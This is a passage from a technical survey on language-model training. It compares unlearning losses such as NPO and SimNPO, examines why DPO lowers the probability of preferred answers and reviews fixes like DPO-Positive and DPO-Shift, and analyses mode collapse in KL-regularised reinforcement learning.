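| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | 84.3 | 3.5 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 77.1 | 45.7 | 61.5 |
| NPO with retain data | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |

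Replacing gradient ascent with NPO raised the benchmark average by less than 4 points, while adding retain data to gradient ascent raised it by almost 28. NPO with retain data scored higher still, but most of the improvement came from the retain data. Results were similar for a smaller model, Phi-3.5 Mini. NPO alone cut its average from 65.0 to 44.1, while NPO with retain data cut it only to 63.2.

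Positive examples on the forgotten questions did not prevent the damage. The model trained with DPO still collapsed, even though DPO had a preferred answer for every rejected one. Ordinary fine-tuning on "I don't know" adds no penalty, yet retain quality fell to 3.5. Training on questions about one person taught the model to give the same answer to questions about others. Some of the ability lost in unlearning must therefore come from training on a narrow set of prompts, whether the training makes outputs more or less likely. The penalties still did far more damage to performance on the general benchmarks.

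The choice of retain data matters for the same reason. When Choi and colleagues used only general instructions as retain data, forget quality and benchmark scores stayed about the same, but retain quality was much worse. The retain loss penalizes only changes that make the retained text less likely. If that text doesn't include people connected to the target, little prevents the model from forgetting them too.

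Adding retain data does not always make gradient ascent work. In Zhang and colleagues' TOFU experiments, gradient ascent with retain data also peaked early and then got worse. They saw the same in a small classifier with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. With or without the retain loss, gradient ascent came to match the retrained model well on the forgotten examples, then diverged from it on the retained ones. When NPO was used with the retain loss, its errors rose slowly and levelled off.

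A likely explanation is that the retain loss and the penalty can balance only if the penalty's push weakens during training. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength on text the model has already forgotten, so the retain loss has to oppose it for as long as training lasts. This may not have mattered for Choi and colleagues because they trained briefly or used enough closely related retain data. NPO's push weakens until the retain loss outweighs it. A bounded loss alone delays collapse, and with suitable retain data it can prevent collapse over a normal training run.

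Choi and colleagues' own method, Opt-Out, adds a penalty on the distance between the model's current and original weights. It raised forget quality to 87.8 and the benchmark average to 63.3, but Choi and colleagues note that the model can still produce gibberish after unlearning.

### Measuring the penalty against an absolute level

NPO compares each text's probability with its value before unlearning. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that this distributes unlearning poorly across texts. A model may have memorised one text thoroughly and barely remember another, but both start with a log-ratio of 0, so NPO pushes both down at full strength. It then keeps pushing down the weakly remembered text even though that text needed little unlearning.

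Their alternative, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the length of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\gamma$ is a margin, which developers often set to 0. With that setting, differentiation gives each text a weight of

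$$\frac{2}{|y|}\cdot\frac{\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. With $\beta = 1$ and the length factor left aside, a text with a mean of 0.95 gets a weight of 0.97 and one with a mean of 0.3 gets 0.46. SimNPO thus pushes less on weakly remembered texts from the first step. Fan and colleagues report better forgetting than with NPO on TOFU.

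Later evaluations were less favourable, though they differ on what goes wrong. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their utility, even with a retain loss. The SimNPO loss is bounded below, but no term in it limits that drift. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), however, describes SimNPO as needing neither a reference model nor an explicit retain objective.

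Li and colleagues found the opposite problem, good utility but weak forgetting. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, where the model is trained to forget 5% of the authors. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Every unlearning method includes a retain loss.

| Method | Forgetting | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.57 | 0.67 |
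| Gradient ascent | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Bootstrapping, tokens | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Bootstrapping, whole answers | 0.53 | 0.70 |

The margin $\gamma$ might account for the disagreement about SimNPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* notes that a higher value makes forgetting stronger and utility worse.

Weighted gradient ascent, which Li and colleagues took from earlier researchers, multiplies the push on each token by $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha = 1$, the push on the token's logit is $p(1-p)$, so it nearly vanishes for unlikely tokens, as in unlikelihood training. Like SimNPO, weighted gradient ascent preserved utility well but removed less of the knowledge. Reducing the push early protects the model partly because it removes less of the unwanted text.

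### Penalising only the words that matter

Even in a text that a model should forget, most words are harmless. In a sentence about where someone was born, the model may need to forget only the name of the city. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways to pick out the unwanted words. One uses GPT-4 to choose them. The other masks each word and has a small language model predict it from the rest of the text. Words that the small model predicts correctly count as general, and the others as unwanted.

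In their TOFU tests of forgetting 5% of the authors, ordinary NPO cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Applying NPO only to words selected by GPT-4 reduced the damage, but utility still fell by 74%. The general words became less likely even though the loss no longer penalised them. We would expect this if the selected words share representations with the words around them.

Zhou and colleagues then added an ordinary likelihood loss on the general words. These words kept their probability, and utility fell much more slowly, while forget quality stayed about the same. So even within the text to be forgotten, penalizing the right words worked better when the model also trained on positive examples.

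The final method also replaces NPO's penalty on probability with a penalty on the unwanted word's logit. This penalty does not reverse the negative phase, so it avoids the squeezing effect.

The logit penalty also has a flaw. In principle, training could reduce the loss without making the model forget anything, because lowering every logit by the same amount satisfies the penalty but leaves every probability unchanged. Zhou and colleagues report that the method was about as effective as NPO at making the model forget and kept most of its utility, so this does not seem to have happened much.

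### When the answer survives in other words

A penalty can make a particular answer less likely without removing the knowledge behind it. Li and colleagues asked a model what language an invented author writes in. Before unlearning, it answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO lowered the probability measure for that answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English."

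To find out how common this is, they collected varied answers from the original model and grouped them by probability. The most likely answers were the closest in meaning to the target, and this group gained probability when gradient ascent or NPO began to suppress the target. The group later lost that probability under gradient ascent, as the model deteriorated, but kept it under NPO. So NPO, the more stable method, also preserved paraphrases better.

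Li and colleagues attribute this to squeezing. The gain is consistent with that explanation, but any loss that lowers the probability of one answer without acting directly on the others would also make the other likely answers more probable. Under either explanation, unlearning can make other wordings of the same answer more likely, because the forget set contains only one of the many wordings the model can produce.

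Their remedy, bootstrapping, adds the model's own likely outputs to the penalty. The token version splits the penalty at each position between the unwanted token, with weight $1-\lambda$, and the model's $k$ likeliest tokens, with total weight $\lambda$. If those $k$ tokens have a combined probability of $P$, the push on any one of them, other than the unwanted token, is

$$p_v\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P}\right).$$

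Under gradient ascent, the push would be $+p_v$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $P = 0.9$, the token version weakens this upward push to $+0.44p_v$. It reverses the push only if $\lambda$ exceeds $P$. The second version samples whole answers from the model and adds them to the forget set, either once before training or repeatedly as the model changes.

In both versions, the target and the likely alternatives steadily lost probability. Penalising whole answers gave the best balance of forgetting and utility in the table above, but its lead over NPO almost disappeared when the same model was trained to forget 10% of the authors. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the whole-answer penalty reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on biology questions to 26%, about what random guessing would give. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58% to 54%, compared with 44%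 after NPO. All these runs included retain data, so they do not show that better-chosen negatives could replace positive examples.

*Leak@k* (2025) reports that unlearned models can still reveal the information they were meant to forget when they sample their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token. It also cites partial model collapse, a method by Yan Scholten and colleagues that uses collapse deliberately. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, its answers tend to become less varied and lose information. The method tries to cause this only for the questions the model should forget, by training it on its own answers to them. If those answers were only sampled, the model could settle on the memorised one, which is often the most likely, so the method has to favour other answers when choosing what to train on. It replaces the penalty with positive examples that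 the model writes itself, so there is no downward push to limit.

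## Is a falling preferred probability harmful, and does a positive term help?

Every preference pair contains a positive example, yet DPO often makes that example less likely. If this drop makes the model's answers worse, developers should add a stronger term that raises the example's probability. But if the drop is a normal part of learning, a stronger term could hinder that learning.

### Why some decline is expected

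Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that DPO should lower the probability of preferred answers. They start from an identity that holds for any trained model and any reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\rho(y)\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right) \le 0$$

The left side is the average log-ratio over answers that the reference model would write. The right side is minus a KL divergence, with the two models in the opposite order from DPO's own penalty. A KL divergence is never negative, because $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$. Putting $t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

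$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\rho(y)\right] \le \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

with equality only if the two models are identical. So any change to the model lowers the log-probability of the reference model's own answers, on average.

The step from there to preferred answers depends on how developers made the reference model. They usually fine-tune on the preferred answers first and use the result as the reference. If that fit is exact, the preferred answers have the same distribution as the reference model's own answers, and their average log-ratio has to fall. If the preferred answers have some other distribution $p_w$, the average is

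$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}\left[\rho(y)\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(p_w \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(p_w \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right).$$

The first term measures how poorly the reference model fits the preferred answers. The worse the fit, the more probability those answers can gain.

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. Developers sample pairs of answers from it, and raters pick the good answer whenever a pair contains one. A quarter of the pairs contain two bad answers, so 25% of the preferred answers are bad. DPO then produces a model that gives the good answer 90% of the time. Relative to the original model, the average log-ratio of the preferred answers is +0.04. If developers had first fine-tuned on the preferred answers, the reference model would give the good answer 75% of the time, and the same final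 model would have an average of −0.09. That average is negative because the final model is rightly less likely than the reference to give the bad answer, which makes up a quarter of the preferred answers.

In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Reddit summaries, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues saw the pattern they expected. When they fine-tuned the model before DPO, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected answers both fell during DPO while the gap between them grew. Without fine-tuning, the average log-ratio showed little trend and stayed above zero for preferred answers. The general formula may also help explain why Tajwar and colleagues saw preferred answers written by other models gain probability.

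But we cannot use the argument to work out how large the fall should be. The identity holds both for a slightly improved model, whose divergence is small, and for a model that writes gibberish, whose divergence is enormous. It also concerns only an average, so it does not limit how far the probability of any individual answer can fall. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues themselves warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of extrapolated answers, which could cause overfitting.

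Keeping the preferred answers as likely as possible has limits of its own. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, calculated how much a model can gain from fine-tuning on preferred answers alone, when it wrote both answers in each pair. Let $a(y)$ be the average chance that answer $y$ beats another answer from the original model. If fine-tuning fits the preferred answers perfectly, the new model's win rate against the original is

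$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}\left[a(y)\right],$$

averaged over prompts. In the example, $a$ is 0.75 for the good answer and 0.25 for the bad one. The variance is 0.0625 and the win rate 62.5%. The model that gives the good answer 90% of the time wins 70%, although it gives the preferred answers a lower average log-probability.

### How much decline is too much

Two groups have compared the fall in probability with the quality of the answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset. As the log-ratio of preferred answers fell on held-out data, win rates first rose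 and then dropped. When the penalty for drifting from the reference was weak, most 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after only a quarter of the data.

They conclude that falling likelihoods are not necessarily a problem and are even needed for improvement. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The models whose likelihoods fell most had also drifted furthest from the reference model in every other respect, so the plots cannot show whether the fall itself helped or hurt. In reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, quality also rises and then falls as the model drifts.

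A small artificial task from the same study shows where the lost probability can go. A network moved through a tree by choosing one of three actions at each step. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned it on one preferred path, then trained it on a single comparison between that path and a rejected one. Under all three losses, both paths lost probability and paths outside the data gained a substantial share.

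Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied larger models (7 and 35 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback and a private dataset. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They tested the models on 433 varied prompts, using a reward model to estimate the chance that each answer would beat one from GPT-3.5 Turbo or another competitor. The models usually answered best when the likelihood they gave to the preferred answers was in the middle of the range. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Answer length had no significant correlation with likelihood, so it does not explain the pattern.

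Shi and colleagues also found a sign that distinguishes a useful decline in the preferred answer's probability from a harmful one. They measured entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly, over the model's ten likeliest next tokens. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first as probability moved from the words of the preferred answer to other plausible words. Later it fell, which they take to mean that words from the preferred answer had become too unlikely and a few others had become dominant. The peak in entropy often coincided with the peak in answer quality. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten likeliest tokens together lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, and answers became more random. A fall in the preferred answer's probability can therefore accompany either concentration on a few tokens, as squeezing predicts, or a spread across many.

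### When few answers are correct

A chat prompt has many good answers, so the one in the dataset can become less likely without harm if other good answers become more likely. Factual questions have fewer good answers. When Shi and colleagues tested their models on two sets of trivia and search questions, the models that assigned higher likelihood to the preferred chat answers tended to recall facts more accurately. A likelihood that suits open-ended conversation can therefore be too low for factual recall.

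Mathematics lies between the two, because a problem has one correct result but many correct derivations. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on competition problems, varying the source of each answer in a pair. The preferred answer was either the dataset's solution or the best of the model's own eight attempts, as judged by GPT-4. The rejected answer came either from a weaker Qwen model or from the model itself, in which case GPT-4 picked the worst of eight attempts. The table shows the share of answers to which GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two tests.

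| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs in which the model wrote both answers worked best, and their rejected answers also lost probability most slowly. Yan and colleagues conclude that a rapid fall in the rejected answer's probability causes the harm. The 13B results fit that explanation, but the 33B model did second best with pairs in which it wrote neither answer. The four datasets also differ in quality and style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a fall in probability.

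The study's name refers to three properties of DPO: a drastic drop in the rejected answer's probability, degradation into merely suppressing that answer, and dispersion of probability to unseen answers. To show them, Yan and colleagues built a three-layer network with four prompts and ten responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the data. When the preferred and rejected responses each started with a probability of 0.12, the preferred ones rose to about 0.6 and then fell, and little probability moved to the unseen responses. Results were worse when the pairs started at 0.02, which was meant to imitate answers from another model.

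Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than the simulation. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each answer's probability and find that

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_l)}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}.$$

The loss's gradients with respect to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the gap between the answers grows. The gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves are unequal. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient for the rejected answer is 100 times as large. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit and the preferred answer's gradient goes to zero. But training changes parameters, and a given change in a logit moves a tiny probability by a tiny amount.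 Differentiating with respect to log-probabilities accounts for this by multiplying each gradient by its own probability.

Yan and colleagues also argue that separate reward models avoid the problem because their two gradients are balanced. But they measure those gradients with respect to rewards, and DPO's gradients are equally balanced with respect to its implied rewards. Something else must therefore cause the decline in their simulation, possibly the network's shared parameters.

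### Adding an upward push

Arka Pal and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in 2024 to stop preferred answers from falling below their starting probability. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\rho(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. Once it becomes less likely than that, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)$, so the upward push on the preferred answer is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. In terms of the gradients from explanation three, a small step then lowers the preferred answer's probability only if $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)\lVert g_w\rVert^2$.

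The penalty discourages displacement but does not prevent it. With $\lambda = 4$, the loss still improves when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls more than five times as far as the preferred one's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly objects that the loss still reaches its optimum when the rejected answer has zero probability and the preferred one has any probability above zero. It also reports that rejected answers still dominate training, which can raise the probability of answers outside the data.

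(Another method with the same abbreviation, DPOP, does almost the opposite. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) leaves the preferred answer's term alone and adds a penalty on the answer the reference model gives when it always picks the likeliest token.)

A simpler repair adds the ordinary likelihood loss on the preferred answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

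Unlike the penalty in DPO-Positive, this term lies outside the sigmoid, so its weight stays constant as the gap between the answers' log-ratios widens. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.005, DPO initially pushes each log-probability with a weight of 0.05, ten times the weight of the added term. When the gap reaches 30, DPO's weight has shrunk to 0.0047, about the same as the added term's. The added term can then recover probability that the preferred answer lost earlier.

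*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) uses this loss for problems with checkable answers. In each round, the model writes several solutions to every problem, developers pair solutions that reach the correct answer with ones that don't, and the next round starts from the newly trained model. The paper reports large improvements on two sets of mathematics problems and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The positive term suits such tasks because every preferred solution reaches a correct answer. But the method also uses fresh samples and repeated rounds, so the total gain does not show how much the term contributes.

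The benefit is less clear for chat. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both used a likelihood term, partly to preserve the format of answers. Shi and colleagues added one to DPO at four strengths and three values of $\beta$. The term barely changed quality when it barely changed the likelihood of preferred answers, and when it did raise that likelihood, it could raise it too far. We would expect this if the term mainly controls how probable preferred answers are, and the best level depends on the task. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments also suggested that the term does little to protect good answers that it does not include.

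### Weakening the downward push

Developers can also change the balance from the other side. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a factor $f$, usually slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w) - f\,\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities. Compared with a DPO step of the same weight, multiplying the downward push by $f < 1$ changes the preferred answer's log-probability in proportion to $(1-f)\,g_w \cdot g_l$, and the gap between the answers in proportion to $(1-f)\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\right)$. For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model on UltraFeedback, the change in the preferred answer's log-probability was positive for 71% of test pairs, and the change in the gap was negative for 82%. So a smaller $f$ usually leaves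 the preferred answer more probable than DPO would, but separates the two answers less.

The harm can be severe when the answers share nearly everything. Suppose a single parameter moves the rejected answer's log-ratio three times as far as the preferred one's. Training lowers both with $f = 0.5$, but with $f = 0.3$ it raises both, and the rejected answer gains three times as fast. If the model has no other parameter that can distinguish the two answers, no weighting can both separate them and raise the preferred one.

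Yang and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with a range of factors. The table gives some of their scores on MT-Bench, out of ten.

| Factor $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

With a factor of 0.95, perplexity on the preferred test answers was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after ordinary DPO. But the factor did not improve either model's MT-Bench score. This is some of the clearest evidence that a large fall in the preferred answers' probability need not make chat answers worse. A few outlier tokens, like those Im and colleagues found, could account for much of the higher perplexity after ordinary DPO.

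Yang and colleagues also report that a judge model preferred DPO-Shift's answers when $f$ was close to 1. But the judge saw the dataset's preferred answer and had to consider how closely each response matched it, which favours a method that keeps that answer likely.

Their most revealing result came with $f = 1.05$, when Llama 3 quickly began to produce unreadable text. If both log-ratios fall by an amount $t$, the quantity in brackets changes by $(f-1)t$. Such a fall doesn't change the ordinary DPO loss, but a factor of 0.95 penalises it and a factor of 1.05 rewards it, however far it goes. Such a small change broke the model, which supports the first explanation because it shows how little the DPO loss does to keep probabilities from falling. The third explanation is also needed to account for how an update against the rejected answer lowers the probability of the preferred one.

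The maths study tested nearly the same repair under the name Flex-DPO, which uses separate values of $\beta$ for the two answers, and it beat ordinary DPO on mathematics. On a poetry task with strict rules of form, Yan and colleagues held the preferred answer's $\beta$ at 0.1 and lowered the rejected answer's. Scores no longer improved consistently below about 0.08, and they warn that too small a value makes the method resemble ordinary fine-tuning.

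### Adjusting the balance for each pair

A fixed factor weakens the penalty even on pairs that the model has not yet learned to separate. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, calculate the factor during training instead, for models that answer questions about images. Write $r = \beta\rho$ for an answer's implied reward. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(r_w - \alpha\, r_l\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}, \qquad \tau = 0.1\left(|y_w| + |y_l|\right)$$

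with $\alpha$ restricted to values between 0 and 1, or between 0.3 and 0.95 in the experiments. Training treats $\alpha$ as a constant, like the gate in Mouiche and Bahi's loss. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the target $\tau$ is 20. If $r_w$ is 5 and $r_l$ is −10, the formula gives 1.5, and the penalty stays at its upper limit. If $r_l$ drops to −30, $\alpha$ becomes 0.5 and the penalty weakens. One flaw is that if the rejected answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model while $r_w$ is still below the target, $\alpha$ is negative. The limits then give the weakest penalty when a stronger one would make sense.

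Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 320,000 private preference pairs. On POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in an image, DPO lowered the larger model's score from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. On a test of following instructions about images, the scores were 0.48 before training, 0.50 with DPO and 0.57 with ACPO. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the POPE score fell back to 86.9, the same as with DPO. But DPO-Shift, with a constant factor of 0.95, reached 89.0 on the larger model, so most of the POPE gain on that model did not require a changing factor. ACPO's advantage over DPO-Shift was greater on the smaller model, where they scored 89.3 and 86.9.

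The ACPO paper attributes DPO's false claims about images to displacement, in which the model falls back on phrases common in text as words that describe the image lose probability. But in the paper's own measurements, the preferred answers' average reward under DPO rose early and then declined, ending near +2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is a log-ratio of +20, so the preferred answers were still far more likely than before training. The POPE score nevertheless fell below its starting value. A model can thus get worse at the task even when preferred answers gain probability overall, and ACPO may help by limiting the damage that penalties on rejected answers do to other text.

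## Is loss of diversity the same failure?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Each story is fluent, and the only sign of a problem is the repetition. This is called mode collapse, and it may have a different cause from the other failures. If the ideal solution to the training problem is itself this narrow, a better choice of which outputs to make less likely won't restore the variety.

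### The target of reward training

The derivation of DPO began with the average reward minus a penalty for drift, which for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Its solution, which the derivation used without proof, is the reward-tilted distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

To check this, solve for the reward, as DPO does, and substitute the result into $J$. The reference model drops out of the logarithms, which leaves

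$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the trained model, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the target. It is an energy-based model with energy $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - r(y)/\beta$. An answer has low energy if the reference model gives it a high probability or if its reward is high.

The normaliser cancels when we compare two answers:

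$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and one wrong answer has the remaining 0.90. If both correct answers get the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds stay at 9 to 1, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, the target probabilities are about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.0004. Both correct answers become about ten times as likely as before, so the rarer one is still only one-ninth as likely as the other.

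Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at $\beta = 0.001$, a commonly used value, a gap of only 0.1 multiplies them by more than $10^{43}$. Small errors in a reward model can therefore determine which of two equally good answers the model still produces after training.

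The penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as avoiding mode collapse. But an answer with odds of 22,000 to 1 against it will probably not appear in a thousand samples.

Researchers often blame loss of diversity on the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty, because minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$ can make a model cover only one peak of a distribution $p$. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens when the model is too simple to represent all the peaks, which is less of a concern for a large network. They also show that reversing the divergence changes the target but still preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers.

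### Samplers without an entropy term

Energy-based models trained with a learned sampler face a similar problem. The sampler is a second network, $q$, that supplies the negatives. To imitate the energy-based model, it must minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[E(y)] - H(q),$$

where the entropy $H(q)$ is larger when $q$ spreads its probability more evenly. For three states with energies 0, 0.1 and 1, the best sampler gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, exactly as the energy-based model does. As Dai and Du note, a sampler trained without the entropy term would put all its probability on the state with the lowest energy.

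The KL penalty supplies an entropy term in reward training, because $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}]$. The weight on entropy shrinks with $\beta$, and the target concentrates on the highest-reward answers.

Experiments with learned samplers give mixed support to this account. In *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019) trained a sampler with an entropy term on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. The sampler produced all 1,000, while WGAN-GP, an image generator without such a term, produced 959. With four digits, the counts were 10,000 and 9,538. But the two systems also differ in other ways. In *No MCMC for me*, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) removed only the entropy term from their system, and it still produced 998 combinations,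 compared with 999 before. In a separate test on single digits, removing the term made the sampler's images far less diverse and lowered the model's log-likelihood from −1,138 to −1,214.

A likely reason for the 998 is that the energy function was also being trained. If a sampler produces too much of one kind of image, the negative phase raises the energy of those images, which pushes the sampler toward other kinds. In preference training, the reward model usually stays fixed, so an answer's reward doesn't fall as the answer becomes too common.

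### When training overshoots the target

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only a single number. In most of them, that number was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

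With equal rewards, the target preserves the starting odds, which explains why training did not even them out. It does not explain why one answer disappeared, unless that answer was already very rare. The path that training takes could explain the loss of a more common answer.

In the example with probabilities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90, suppose that each answer has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no penalty for drift. The gradient for a correct answer's logit is that answer's probability times the probability of a wrong answer. This is 0.081 for the common correct answer and 0.009 for the rare one, so the common answer's logit initially rises nine times as fast. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, the odds between the two have grown from 9:1 to about 240:1. A KL penalty would eventually restore the original odds, but its effect is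 weak when $\beta$ is small.

Part of the loss of diversity looks like squeezing, since penalising a wrong answer raises the other logits in proportion to their probability. But training with only rewards has the same average effect on the logits as training with only penalties, so a model can lose diversity this way even if training never penalises an output.

### Choosing the target directly

If the target is too narrow, developers can specify a better one. Muhammad Khalifa, Hady Elsahar and Marc Dymetman proposed this in 2020. They describe the desired distribution $p$ as an energy-based model, which can include requirements on the outputs as a whole, such as that half of all generated biographies should be about women. They then train an ordinary language model to match it by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi)$. The update is

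$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\nabla \log \pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right].$$

The left-hand side is maximum likelihood with samples from $p$ as the data. The right-hand side gives the same update using samples from the current model, each weighted by its target probability divided by its probability under the model. If the target gives two answers equal shares and the model produces them 90% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0.56 and 5. The average pushes on their logits are −0.4 and +0.4, and they vanish once the model matches the target. No weight is negative, so the only downward push comes from the ordinary negative phase. However, training is noisy because an answer the model almost never samples gets an enormous weight when it does appear.

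Korbak and colleagues connect this approach to reward training in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argue that maximising reward alone is a flawed objective for language models because it makes the distribution collapse. With a KL penalty, the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the target distribution is the posterior.

Later methods have changed the target while keeping the reinforcement learning. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but unlikely answers:

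$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

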